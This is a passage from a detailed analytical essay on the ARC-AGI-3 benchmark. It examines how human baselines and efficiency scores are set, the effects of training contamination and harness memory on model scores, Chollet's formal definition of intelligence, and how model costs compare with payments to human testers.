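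The launch publicity for ARC-AGI-3 compared a human score of 100% with AI scores below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these figures are on different scales. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an RHAE score, which also depends on the number of moves. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't measure the gap, though it was certainly very wide at the time.

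### The median of those who got through

The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with either four or five finishers the baseline is the third-lowest count. ARC Prize calculates each level separately, so the baseline for a whole game combines moves from different people and may not match any one person's playthrough.

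The baseline for each level excludes anyone who got stuck on it. In the game su15, for example, three of the thirteen players finished all nine levels, and nobody else got past level 4. The baseline for levels 5 to 9 is therefore set by the second-fastest of three people, and those levels carry 35/45, or 78%, of the game's weight. On level 1, which at least ten people completed, the baseline is much closer to ordinary performance.

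An AI that matches the baseline on su15 has done something that ten of the thirteen testers did not do. ARC Prize's documentation describes the baseline as reflecting "typical proficient human performance". A baseline for the typical tester, proficient or not, would have to include the people who got stuck, for example by ranking them as slower than everyone who finished. In 15 of the 25 public games, the median tester would then have no move count for the last level, because more than half of the testers never completed it.

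ARC Prize may leave out people who never finished because the ratio can't be calculated without the number of moves a person took to finish. Counting only finishers is practical, but it means that a score of 100% represents the middle of a selected group. On the hardest levels, that group can be so small that one unusual player shifts the baseline, which adds to the sampling error in the comparison.

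### The scoring change of April 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was stricter, set at the second-lowest number of moves among the ten testers. ARC Prize ignored the best run because it might have been an outlier. Chollet defended the choice in the Hacker News discussion by pointing out that even the best first-time player used far more moves than necessary, since everyone has to explore. He called the baseline "very achievable" and thought most people in the discussion would do significantly better.

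According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as the human baseline on 14 April and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. It gave two reasons, both based on submissions for the public games.

The first was luck. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. With a baseline close to that minimum, an unlucky player would lose many points for a choice that had nothing to do with reasoning. The second was that an excellent player could fail to reach 100%. Under the original cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level couldn't make up the lost points by beating it by a wide margin on every other level.

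Changing the baseline can have a large effect because the formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the AI's move count. Suppose the second-best player completed a level in 20 moves and the median player in 26. An AI that used 26 moves would have scored (20/26)², or 59%, under the old second-best baseline and 100% under the new median baseline.

ARC Prize described the overall effect as marginal, about half a percentage point for both people and AI. A small effect is unsurprising for AI because every leading model then scored below 1%, and multiplying such a low score still gives a low score. The Decoder reported launch scores from 0.00% to 0.37%, and the revised figures run from 0.1% to 0.5%. The same change would have affected the score of a system close to the baseline far more. The figure for people is harder to explain, since a median player who had been well behind the second-best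 one should have gained many points.

Part of the explanation may be that the change did not make the baseline easier on some of the levels that fewest people completed, which are often late levels with large weights. If only two or three people complete a level, both the old and new rules use the second-fastest of them. This applies to the last level of five public games, including su15.

On the same day, ARC Prize released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games. Anyone comparing results on the public games from before and after 14 April needs to check both the scoring rules and the game version.

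### Squaring the ratio

The most frequent complaint about the formula is that it squares efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* defends this with the example of an AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline. An unsquared ratio would give it half marks, which ARC Prize considers too generous for a system that is clearly less efficient than a person. Chollet said that Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure, had inspired the formula, and he called it "pretty standard". But that measure uses the unsquared ratio, so the squaring is ARC Prize's own addition.

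momom2 objects that squaring, together with the extra weight on later levels, makes the score informative only when an AI approaches human performance. The arithmetic supports this. If an AI improves from five times the baseline to four times the baseline, its level score rises from 4% to about 6%. If it improves from 1.2 times the baseline to the baseline itself, its score rises from 69% to 100%. Squaring is a poor choice for tracking early progress, but it helps to detect a small remaining deficit. momom2 goes too far in calling the result close to a binary measure of whether the AI "matches best human or not", because the baseline is no longer the best human and scores such as the 72.8% above are perfectly possible.

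Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion, famouswaffles, complained that the score combines whether the AI can solve the games with how many moves it needs. Similar low scores can therefore result from very different behaviour. In a five-level game, an AI that matches the baseline on level 1 and then gets stuck scores 6.7%, while an AI that completes every level but takes four times as many moves as the baseline scores 6.25%.

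In the preview competition that ARC Prize ran in the summer of 2025 with an earlier version of the score, one entry completed five levels and scored 8.04%, while another completed 13 levels and scored only 6.71%. The second entry used about 109,000 actions, compared with about 12,000 for the first. After the competition, ARC Prize decided to distinguish between games completed, levels completed and score.

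The cap in step 6 removes most of this ambiguity at high scores. In a ten-level game, an AI that misses the last level can score at most 45/55, or 82%, and the limit is lower in shorter games. A score above 82% on any game with six to ten levels therefore means that the AI completed every level, and that any points it lost were for using too many moves.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI when it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. Chollet argued that this makes basically no difference to the final score. An AI that needs more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. His claim is sound for systems that stay slow throughout, but it is much weaker for those that learn late, because levels come in a fixed order. An AI that is cut off on level 2 presumably can't go on to level 3. If it would have understood the game a few moves later and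 played the rest well, the cutoff could keep it from scoring on most of the game.

### Instructions and incentives

In its post on the study, ARC Prize maintains that people and AI received identical information. It reports that both got the same prompt and a list of available actions, and that neither learned that this was an ARC test. The paper reproduces the prompt for AI models, which tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The prompt doesn't mention that the number of moves affects the score.

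Human testers may have known more than the AI models about the need to use few actions. One person who believed they had been a tester recalled that the instructions mentioned keeping the number of actions low. The paper gives this some support, reporting that some participants restarted a level after finding the solution to complete it more efficiently. They would have had little reason to do so unless they thought the number of actions mattered. If people were trying to save actions while AI models were only trying to win, the comparison favoured people.

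The payments, by contrast, may have made the baseline easier for an AI to match. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, and the same tester recalled that this encouraged solving quickly over using few actions. Someone in a hurry might press keys to see what happens instead of stopping to think, which would raise the human move counts.

Nobody has established which effect was larger. A simple test would be to run the same model with and without an instruction to use as few moves as possible. A large difference would mean that part of the measured gap came from the wording of the prompt.

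### What a randomly chosen person would score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes requirements for human baselines that make sense for other benchmarks too. It requires evaluators to describe how they recruited people, disclose any likely sampling bias and report important differences between the human and AI tests. Evaluators must also justify how they summarize human performance unless they use the mean or the same measure they use for the AI.

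ARC Prize meets much of this standard. It describes the sessions and payments, gives reasons for using the median, and has released recordings that others can check. But it summarises human and AI performance differently. The AI's score is an average over all its games, including those it fails, while the human baseline comes only from people who completed the level.

In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called Imnimo proposed scoring humans and AI on the same scale. For each game, one person who attempted it would be chosen at random, and their moves would be scored as though an AI had made them. Imnimo found the AI scores very hard to interpret without knowing whether this human score would be 90% or 50%.

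Critics have made rough estimates of a typical person's score. scaling01 assumed that the median person solves 60% of the games and uses 1.5 times as many moves as the baseline, which gives 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or 26.7%. This estimate uses the launch rules and ignores the credit people would earn for levels completed in games they didn't finish. momom2 estimated an average score of 40% to 80% under the current rules by reading the paper's graphs with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

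ARC Prize's figures for the public games can be used to calculate an upper limit on the average human score. For each game, ARC Prize lists how many levels the ten best runs completed. A person who completed five of seven levels can score at most 15/28, or 54%, however few moves they used. Applying the same cap to every run gives a maximum average for each game. Even if every unlisted run got as far as the published figures allow, the average over the 25 games would be only about 64%.

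The real average must be lower, because this calculation assumes that nobody used more moves than the baseline, when nearly half of the people who completed a typical level did. The upper part of momom2's range is therefore too high for the public games.

GPT-6 Astra's lower score of 62.7% is already close to this limit, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Astra played the harder semi-private games, while the published human recordings cover only the public ones. On the public games, an AI would overtake the average tester at a score below 64%, but would need 100% to match the baseline.

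## What training and interface do to the measured gap

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves from the moment the player sees the first screen. What an AI system learned before then doesn't add to the count, and neither does the help its software gives it between moves. The gap between the system's score and the human baseline can therefore close while its ability to learn stays the same. Its developers might have trained it on so many similar tasks that little in the test is new to it, or the evaluator might have switched to a harness that lets it remember more of what it has worked out.

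### Practising until little is new

Secret test puzzles stop a system from memorising answers. That was enough protection while AI systems could only solve puzzles very close to the ones they had trained on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can manage puzzles somewhat further away. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could therefore prepare a model for secret puzzles without ever seeing one:

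1. Ask a model to generate more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have a model solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically, which is possible because ARC puzzles have definite right answers.
4. Train the model on the reasoning it produced.
5. Start again with the improved model.

This loop can produce millions of puzzles. If the secret puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, most of the secret puzzles will resemble something in the training data. A million invented puzzles will probably include several in which a line bounces off an obstacle. A person works out that rule from two or three examples, while the model may only have to recognise it. Both get the answer right, so the scores show no gap, although the model needed far more practice.

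ARC Prize believes that this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize presents the puzzles as grids of numbers, and its prompt neither mentions ARC-AGI nor explains which number stands for which colour. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC-AGI's colour code. The grids don't contain that code, so Gemini's training data almost certainly included ARC-AGI material.

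Beyond that, the colour code is only weak evidence of the full loop, and it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. The puzzles have been public since 2019, and so has software that draws them in colour. A model could have learned the code from a few lines of such software without practising a single puzzle. A better test would use new puzzles that people find as hard as the public ones but whose rules are unlike theirs. A model that had relied on dense practice should do much worse on the new puzzles, while people should do about as well as before.

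### o3 and the public puzzles

When Chollet announced the 75.7% score for OpenAI's o3, he described the model as "trained on the ARC-AGI-1 Public Training set", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). OpenAI said the training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). If that means 75% of the 400 public training puzzles, o3 had trained on about 300.

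Training o3 on these puzzles broke no rule, since ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose, and three hundred puzzles are far too few to cover the range of possible puzzles densely. But the training makes o3's score harder to compare with the scores of people, or of models that had not trained on the puzzles.

OpenAI did not train the version of o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI. That version scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort, far below the earlier version. The whole difference can't be attributed to the practice puzzles, because the released o3 was also a different model, had less computation available and had been tuned for chat. At medium effort it also failed to return seven of its 100 answers, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Measuring the effect of the practice would require training the same model twice, once with the puzzles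 and once without.

### Training for unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 was designed with this problem in mind, so its private games differ greatly from its public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which is preparation for particular public games, from domain-specific overfitting, which is preparation for this type of game in general, for instance by training on many invented lookalikes. The private set protects against the first but offers less protection against the second, because a developer who generates thousands of instruction-free grid games may cover many of the private games' mechanics without knowing what they are.

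ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to discount gains from such preparation "to the extent possible". It can refuse to test a system built for the benchmark, but it has no direct way to discount what a company put into a general-purpose model's training.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private games in July 2026. The previous best was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. This raises the question of whether Anthropic trained it on similar games. No one has shown that it did, and Anthropic had not explained the gain.

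Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Witness, could serve as a check. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt replied that the unusual game might be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though far smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3.

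Ning's comparison is suggestive, but the size of a gain also depends on how the benchmark is scored. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, so the same improvement in play can look larger there than on a test that doesn't. The puzzle whose rules Opus 5 stated before moving is stronger evidence, because the model hadn't learned those rules from the game.

GPT-6 Astra overtook Opus 5 in September. ARC Prize's detailed evaluation of Astra does not discuss training data, so it is unclear whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, provides some indirect evidence. It appeared in August 2026, a few weeks before Astra's release. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schema* that Astra won 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness, and 11 at medium effort. The games consist of short strings of letters, numbers and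 symbols, so practice on coloured grids should help only a little. Astra's ability to discover rules evidently extends beyond ARC-AGI's format, although training on many kinds of puzzle games could produce the same result.

Earlier training can also hurt performance. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded attempts, the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the switch and matching symbols, as Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

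### Remembering the last move

A language model can use information from earlier requests only if the surrounding software, called the harness, includes it in the current one. In a game of several hundred moves, what the model remembers therefore depends on the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, and identifies two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol lost the record of its early moves as well.

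OpenAI changed both features. It kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises an overlong conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens, the small chunks of text in which models read and write. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester would score 48% on these games, which is consistent with the upper limit of about 64% calculated above. By this estimate, changing the two settings reduced the gap between Sol and the average tester from about 35 points to about 10, a reduction of more than two-thirds with no change to the model.

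OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the result covers only the public games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it uses a standardised setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

The finding also changes how we should read ARC Prize's earlier study of failed attempts. In one common failure, a model completed a level but didn't apply what it should have learned to the next. GPT-5.5 also kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing. A model that forgets its reasoning after every move might well do both. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the failures of Opus 4.7, which tended to stick to a wrong theory.

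### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

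| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, where the highest and lowest scores are only 3.2 points apart, compared with 45.2 points with the Standard harness. Extra thinking seems to make up for some of the lost memory, as one would expect if the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game on every move. It doesn't make up for all of it, since Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

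The two bottom rows are odd, because with the Standard harness Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. A model on the "none" setting may do its thinking in the visible reply, where the harness can keep it, while a model on "low" does some of it in hidden reasoning that the harness throws away. If so, the gain of 61.5 points in the bottom row must come mostly from how the Provider Adapter handles the conversation, since there would be little hidden reasoning to preserve. ARC Prize changed both features at once, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

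Most of the points Astra lost with the Standard harness probably came from games it never finished. ARC Prize counts 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, across the public and semi-private games. The 80 games and six settings make 480 combinations if Astra played them all. Since it presumably solved nearly all of them with the Provider Adapter, it must have solved only about a third with the Standard harness.

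With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity by its measure of action efficiency. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, specifies that the 96% refers to levels Astra completed. On that reading, Astra finished the other 4% without beating the baseline, and levels it didn't finish aren't counted. With an overall score of 98.6%, Astra can't have left many levels unfinished. ARC Prize gives no such figures for the Standard harness, so the claim of parity depends on results from the Provider Adapter, which let Astra keep its memory.

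When Astra had to choose what to remember in the game s5i5, it invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the controls and the next steps of its plan. One entry reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. The Standard harness therefore tests note-taking along with learning, and a model that understood a game but described it badly in its notes would lose points.

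ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside research team's harness that lets a model write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for a good sequence of moves. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened on screen. ARC Prize describes this behaviour without giving a score, and it attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

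### Which condition matches a person

ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A tester who suspected on move 12 that a switch changed the symbol's shape still remembered that suspicion, and the reasons for it, on move 13.

The code-tool runs are therefore a poor match for human play. A program can try thousands of moves in a simulation without any of them counting towards the score, while a person has to do the same planning in their head.

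The Standard harness differs from the human test in the opposite direction. Its human equivalent would be a relay in which each tester makes one move, writes a note and hands the game to someone who has never seen it. People would surely need more moves that way, and some would never finish. The Provider Adapter is closer to ordinary play, in which players remember what they were thinking.

Preserved reasoning isn't an exact match either, because it can hold a long, precise record of positions and attempts that people can't keep in mind without paper. It partly serves as the scratch pad that testers weren't allowed. Compaction makes the record less exact and so perhaps more like human memory, but nobody has measured whether a compacted record holds more or less than a tester remembers after 200 moves.

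People also see the game as a picture, while models in the official setup have received a grid of numbers. Banwait tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with both formats on the first level of ls20. The model failed after 200 to 300 moves when given numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 moves when given a picture of the same board. This was a single trial on one easy level, so the size of the difference means little.

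*ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that neither perception nor the format limits the leading models, because some harnesses let them solve games through the same interface. Those results show that the right software can overcome the obstacle, but it may still hold back a model without such software. If the format does put models at a disadvantage, the scores from early 2026 exaggerated the gap in learning.

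The Provider Adapter is the fairer of the two harnesses for testing whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, because the human baseline came from people with intact memories. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because it treats every model the same.

### Why 99.9% needs its companion

ARC Prize reports both results for much the same reasons. It says the Standard harness supplies everything a player needs to solve the games and allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It also believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The leaderboard now shows both results with separate labels.

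This was a change of policy. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* had said that the official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning no special software beyond a common prompt. But the paper objected mainly to software designed for the benchmark, and it predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' own products. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that prediction, since OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

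EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. On the official setup at high effort, Astra scored 54.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.16%, a like-for-like gain of about 25 points. Comparing Opus 5's score with Astra's 99.9% exaggerates the progress between models. It gives a gain of about 70 points, most of which may be due to the change of harness. Opus 5 might also have done much better with its own developer's features.

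The higher figure is also harder to check, because ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. Gemini's visible reasoning showed that it knew the colour code, but similar evidence about Astra would go unnoticed if it appeared in the hidden reasoning. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize can inspect everything Astra carries from one move to the next.

Astra learned nearly all the games once it had access to its earlier reasoning, so quoting 62.7% alone would also mislead. It would suggest that more than a third of the games were too hard for Astra to learn.

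### Harnesses designed for the games

A team from Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that lets a model run Python code to search its own history for whatever is relevant to the next move. On a variant of the game tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the same model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder likewise described the 97.1% as a result on a known game. The paper's account of the experiment doesn't quite support that reading. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Since tr87 isn't one of those three games, the harness apparently carried over to one new game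 and failed on another, which shows that transfer was very uneven. It may also matter that few people finished bp35.

By the autumn, harnesses were getting near-perfect scores on all 25 public games. The most thorough study is Zeng and colleagues' work on Schema, a harness that makes a model write its theory of a game as a program. Schema runs the program against every move made so far and reports each wrong prediction, so that the model can correct its theory. The model then searches for a plan inside the program, which uses no moves in the game. Schema carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

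Zeng and colleagues tested three models, one of them at two effort settings. The four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got the highest score, up from 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness that already allowed notes and code. With Schema, it used 57% as many moves as the human baseline over all 183 levels.

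They also removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered, using Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The last row has the largest drop. In ls20, for example, the version that didn't stop acted as if refuelling stations could be used more than once. It carried on for 42 moves after the first sign that they couldn't, and ran out of energy.

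Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. ARC Prize could answer that Schema supplies a method people bring to the games themselves, which is to form a theory, test it and drop it when a prediction fails, so testing with Schema measures how well a model can follow that method. But Schema is more general than a set of tricks for ARC-AGI-3, because it contains no instructions for particular games and also helped Astra win all 21 public DiG-bench games.

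All of Schema's ARC-AGI-3 scores come from public games, which its designers could study. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists such results, warns that public-set scores are self-reported and that the foundation doesn't normally verify them. Some are hard to interpret, such as the self-reported 99.99% that Banwait lists for GPT-5.5 on the public games with provider adapters. OpenAI's stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 38.3% on the same games with retained reasoning and compaction, so GPT-5.5 probably had further help.

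Banwait's own system, Sarbloh, combines an open-weight model with software that describes the objects on the screen and guesses what each is for. It scored 63.5% on the public games in a single pass and 16.53% on the hidden games of ARC Prize's competition. Overfitting can't explain the whole drop, because the hidden games are harder by design and Banwait calculated the public score somewhat differently. But the software's guesses were right only about half the time or less on games that Banwait hadn't used in designing it, which suggests that overfitting explains part of the drop.

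A model can also reach a high public score by using what another model has learned. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100% and also wrote manuals. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model from Google, then scored 96.42% using those manuals. This score is close to the human baseline, but the people who set that baseline had to discover the rules without a manual.

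## Which efficiency is compared: actions, data, compute or money

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule measures efficiency by counting moves. Gemini 3.7 Flash used no moves to read its manuals, so the knowledge it gained from them did not count against its score. The score also leaves out what a model learned in training and how long it thinks between moves. Chollet's original definition of intelligence was stricter because it counted both the practice a learner needs and the knowledge it starts with.

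### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet states his definition using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. This length is called the string's algorithmic complexity, H(s). A million zeros contain little information because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin flips contain a lot because a program that prints them almost always has to list them. The relative version, H(s | k), is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it can use k as input, so H(s | k) is smaller the more k helps.

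For each task, Chollet takes the shortest program that performs it at a chosen level of skill. Call this the solution, S. Let L₀ be the learner before it starts, and let T be the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice material. The formula uses three quantities, each measured relative to the complexity of the solution:

- **Generalisation difficulty** is H(S | T, L₀) / H(S). It is the share of the solution that is still missing when both the perfect practice program and the learner's starting state are available.
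- **Priors** are (H(S) − H(S | L₀)) / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already supplies.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the learner meets during practice. At each step, it equals the amount by which the latest data shortens what is still missing from the solution, given what the learner knows by then. Chollet adds up the steps and divides by H(S).

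One task then contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the possible sequences of practice, weighted by their probability, and then over all the tasks in question, weighted by how much each task matters.

The invented figures below show how the formula treats three learners that reach the same skill, set at 1.

| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
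|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: knows little, learns fast | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B: knows little, learns slowly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C: knows a lot beforehand | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

B's experience can exceed 1 because information that a learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. A and C need the same amount of practice, so they would score equally on a test that counted only practice. But C's result is less than a fifth of A's, because its prior knowledge increases the denominator and leaves less to generalise.

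The formula covers information only. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other resources that someone might want a learner to use efficiently, but leaves them out of the definition.

### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can calculate the algorithmic complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all possible strings, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, and print it. But that program would be much shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would also be less than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

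The logician Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function stays within any fixed distance of the true complexity, so approximation doesn't solve the problem. If one did, subtracting that distance from it would give a computable lower bound that grows without limit, which the argument above also rules out. Finding a short program that produces a string shows that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

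Gurevich also objects that the result depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this, because switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but a fixed amount can greatly change a ratio. In Gurevich's example, a task has a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 in one language. In another language, every complexity is larger by 1,000,000, as it might be if every program needed a long standard header. The task's generalisation difficulty is then 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is close to the maximum of 1.

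Gurevich accepts that choosing a language with as little built-in knowledge as possible would work in principle. He also thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really need the formalism, which can serve as inspiration instead. That seems right. The formula is useful mainly as a list of what a fair comparison must account for.

### What ARC-AGI measures instead

Chollet considered it generally impractical to measure priors exactly, so he tried to hold them constant in his benchmark by assuming only core knowledge. All solvers get the same few examples, which fixes their experience within the test. Secret puzzles with new rules are meant to keep generalisation difficulty high, although nobody has quantified that difficulty. The benchmark therefore measures only skill, as the share of puzzles solved.

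ARC-AGI-3 does nearly the reverse. It sets the skill required, finishing the level, and measures how much experience the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a practical test of novelty that resembles the theory. Its designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The test only compares games with one another, so it can't detect whether a game resembles something in a model's training data.

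Moves are only a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense. A player who already understands a maze learns nothing from walking twenty squares to the exit, but the walk still counts as twenty moves. A single lucky click may reveal the central rule of a game.

*ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless claims that the number of moves combines data, time, computation and risk, and calls this an "opinionated decision". The claim is reasonable for data and risk, because a player who makes fewer moves usually sees fewer screens and has fewer chances to lose. It fails for time and computation, because an AI system could think for an hour before every move without affecting its score.

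### What a game costs

In ARC Prize's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. On these figures, Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as a person.

The published move counts come from a different run, at maximum effort, which cost $17,332, or $315 per game. In that run, Astra used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline on the same games, but it cost about 25 times as much as a human attempt.

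The human figure of $12.78 is less certain than it looks. It is the cost of an attempt, and people finished only 42% of their recorded attempts on the public games. At that rate, each finished game cost $12.78/0.42 plus the $5 bonus, or about $35, which reduces the ratio for the 99.9% run from 27 to about ten. The ratio may be even smaller on the semi-private games, which are harder, so people probably finished fewer of them. The figure of nine games per session is also hard to reconcile with the paper's count of 2,893 attempts by 486 people, about six each. The foundation's rule against counting very short attempts may explain some of the difference. At six attempts per session, the fee comes to about $19 per attempt.

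Cost also depends on the harness. At high reasoning effort, Astra cost $40,705 with the Standard harness and scored 54.8%, while the Provider Adapter run at the same setting cost less than half as much. With the Provider Adapter, the run with no reasoning effort cost the most of the six settings, at $23,457, and the run at maximum effort cost the least. Better decisions at higher effort may have saved enough moves to offset the cost of the extra reasoning.

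### The price of a brain

ARC Prize notes that a tester's fee mostly pays for their time and willingness to take part, so ARC Prize also estimates the cost of the energy the tester's brain uses. It assumes a brain uses 20 watts and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A 90-minute session then uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents, or about 0.067 cents per game. Astra's cost of $342 per game is roughly half a million times as much.

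The foundation calls brain energy a closer proxy for comparison with AI, but this ratio compares electricity with a retail price. OpenAI's price reflects chips, buildings and staff as well as power, and may include a profit or a loss. The brain's 0.067 cents includes no equivalent of these, and excludes the energy used by the rest of the tester's body.

An energy comparison would need the electricity that Astra used, which ARC Prize doesn't report. If electricity made up 1% of the price, a figure chosen only for illustration, Astra would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, roughly 5,000 times as much as the brain. The ratio would be a hundred times larger if the full price were counted as electricity.

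Money is no better as a measure of learning. The $115 fee reflects what people near San Francisco will accept for a session of games, and Astra's price reflects OpenAI's costs and competition. If OpenAI halved its prices, the cost gap would halve without Astra learning any faster. Price matters when deciding whether to hire a person or run a model, but energy, computation or data would be better measures for studying learning.

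### A childhood of words

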